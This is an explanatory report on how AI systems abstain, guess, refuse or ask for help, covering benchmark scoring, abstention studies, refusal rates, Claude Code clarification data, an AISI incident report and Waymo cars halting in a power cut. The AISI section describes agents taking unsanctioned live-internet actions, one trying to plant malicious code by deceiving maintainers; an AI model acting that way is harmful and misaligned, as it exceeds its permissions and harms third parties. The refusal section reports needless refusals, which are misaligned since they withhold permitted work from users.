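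Two of the reasoning models were built from known, openly available models, so Kirichenko and colleagues could compare each with its predecessor. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. They also tested Tülu 3, whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised training and direct preference optimisation, then got worse during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Rewarding only correct answers could explain this without any reversion, because it favours guessing over abstaining.

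The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a question but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave one reasoning model a larger reasoning budget, its accuracy on ordinary questions rose, but it abstained no more often, and sometimes less. A written instruction describing when not to answer increased abstention without significantly increasing needless abstentions.

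### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because most benchmarks reward it. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A declines the other 40, while model B guesses and gets four of them right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, B wins 64 to 60. If a wrong answer loses a point and declining still earns zero, A wins 60 to 28.

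*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that use right-or-wrong grading with no credit for expressing uncertainty. It adds that reward models can inherit people's preference for confident, fluent answers. Training a model to score well on these benchmarks, or with such a reward model, therefore tends to teach it to guess.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that false statements can arise before any of this grading, during pretraining. Their proof uses the language model to classify statements. It mixes valid statements and random false ones in equal proportions, and counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false statements. The rate at which the model generates false statements then satisfies

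$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the classifier's error rate, $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the model's error rate is at least 20% minus the last two terms. The first of those terms is about 0.003 for birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

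Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer a birthday it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would fit the training text very poorly.

The proof applies to models straight after pretraining, and later training can teach them to decline to answer. The argument about grading shows that developers have an incentive to encourage guessing, but not how strongly they respond to it. Kalai and colleagues want the scoring of the main benchmarks to change, because a few extra tests for false answers would have little influence by comparison.

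### How often recent models decline and err

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and penalises wrong answers. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer neither raises nor lowers it. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't right, including partial answers and refusals.

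Together, these figures determine how often a model was right, wrong or neither. The table shows these rates for two models on the current questions and for GPT-5.5 on an older set, calculated from figures that Artificial Analysis published in April 2026.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Older set | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
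| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon, but Carbon had the higher net score because it gave far fewer wrong ones. A benchmark that counted only right answers would reverse their order, as in the example of models A and B. The photograph game's penalty of 4 points for a mistake would widen the difference, with Fable 5.1 losing an average of 0.20 points per question and Carbon gaining about 0.40.

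Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, and most of the shortfall comes from questions it declined or only partly answered. When it gave a complete answer, it was wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless treats the score as a sign that even the best models are far from reliable.

A model can also have a low hallucination rate while knowing little. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score was not among the top three. It must therefore have answered less than half of the questions correctly and declined or partly answered roughly half.

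A year earlier, the lowest rate was much higher, at 28% for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The questions have changed since then, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Even so, it would be wrong to assume that the models in *AbstentionBench*, which date from 2024 and early 2025, represent current ones.

Newer models don't always decline to answer more often than older ones. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, according to its system card, the technical report Anthropic published with the model in September 2026. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Using more computation to answer can have a similar effect. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a higher effort setting often turned "I don't know" into a wrong answer.

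An update can also change error rates within weeks. In October 2026 OpenAI revised GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. On a set of health questions, its answers were 12% shorter and its length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2.

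Carbon's developers probably trained it deliberately to decline some questions, since developers can teach a model to say "I don't know" by using that as the label for unfamiliar questions. The public scores can't confirm this or show whether a question was unlike the training data or merely about an obscure fact.

### Needless refusals

A model can also refuse a harmless request that it could have answered because it is too cautious. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish refusals based on safety, copyright or company policy from abstentions on questions without a definite answer. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a weapon because it recognises the request, so a refusal does not always mean that the input is unfamiliar.

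Developers try to reduce needless refusals without making the model comply with harmful requests, and these goals don't always conflict. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models. For the earlier Opus 4.6, thezvi gives a refusal rate of 0.04% on harmless requests with plenty of context.

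According to Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A model that gives fewer dangerous answers has therefore not necessarily become better at telling dangerous requests from safe ones.

Some refusals come from safeguards outside the model. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that Claude Fable 5.2, released that month, triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. Such a change could come from the model, the safeguards or both. Developers design this caution deliberately, whether they train a model to refuse requests or use an external filter to block them.

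### Agents that stop to ask

An AI agent that is unsure how to proceed can ask its user instead of guessing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller.

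Anthropic's page doesn't include the underlying percentages. According to a blog post by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. If turns on complex tasks involve more decisions, the agent has more occasions to ask in each one, so it could ask in a larger share of turns without being less certain about each decision.

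Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping is similarly mixed. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. In another 12% it stopped to ask for missing passwords or other access, which has little to do with uncertainty about the right answer, and in 11% to ask for approval before acting.

This caution comes partly from training, as Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. Other pauses are programmed. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* lists built-in requests for permission to run commands or edit files. These appear whether or not the model is uncertain. Users can turn on automatic approval, which was fully on in about 20% of new users' sessions and over 40% of sessions run by users who had completed 750 sessions.

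Anthropic takes the result as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The study also used Claude to rate how complex each task was, but didn't measure how far the task was from the training data, and complexity is a poor substitute for that. Writing a compiler is complex, but it may be much more familiar to a model than a one-line change in an obscure programming language, because the training data may include many compilers.

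### Agents that kept going

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed much less cautious behaviour during a test of cybersecurity skills in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

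The conditions differed greatly from ordinary use:

- AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.
- It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse.
- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended limits.
- Nobody had explicitly told the agents not to target real people.

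The faulty prompts don't fully explain what happened, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the information to solve the task as intended. AISI also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't give reliable rates for either model, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind.

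Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had both gone through safety training, and AISI says that explicit prohibitions had not previously seemed necessary for such models. In these 10 runs, the trained caution did not stop the agents, and the filters that might have done so were off. When the task seemed impossible, the agents continued to act skilfully instead of becoming passive, so the episode resembles the capable pursuit of a wrong goal more than a simple loss of competence.

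The two studies used different models, tasks and safeguards, and Claude Code had a user available to answer its questions. Together, they therefore don't show that agents ask for help on moderately hard tasks and break rules on very hard ones. Neither study measured how far its tasks were from the models' training data, so they also can't show whether unfamiliarity makes agents more or less cautious.

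### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that Waymo driverless taxis stopped during rides across the city. Videos showed several standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

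Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and they worked during smaller power cuts.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But so many sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused its service in the area and directed its cars to pull over and park.

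Such a backlog can form quickly. As an invented example, suppose a support team can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receives 20. If a power cut raises the number to 150, the queue grows by 50 every minute. After half an hour, 1,500 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Each car is following a rule that works well when few others need help.

The delays also spread from car to car. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if the remote support system treats each car separately. The same problem limits theories in which an uncertain agent defers to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter's guarantee is for one agent whose mentor can always take over, so it doesn't cover thousands of agents that might all need the mentor at once.

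The confirmation checks were programmed caution. Some driving agents trained by imitation learn never to move off again once they have stopped, and from the street this looks much the same. Waymo's explanation of the checks distinguishes the two cases, but the company has an interest in how the public sees the incident, and its explanation doesn't include how many cars waited or for how long.

A single dark traffic light was also a familiar input, since the cars had a rule for it. This power cut differed from earlier ones in the number of lights that were dark at once. A test of one car at one junction would have missed the problem, however strange the junction looked.

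Waymo responded by sending its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but it also makes the whole fleet depend on the same information. If it were wrong, many cars could drive with too little caution at the same time.
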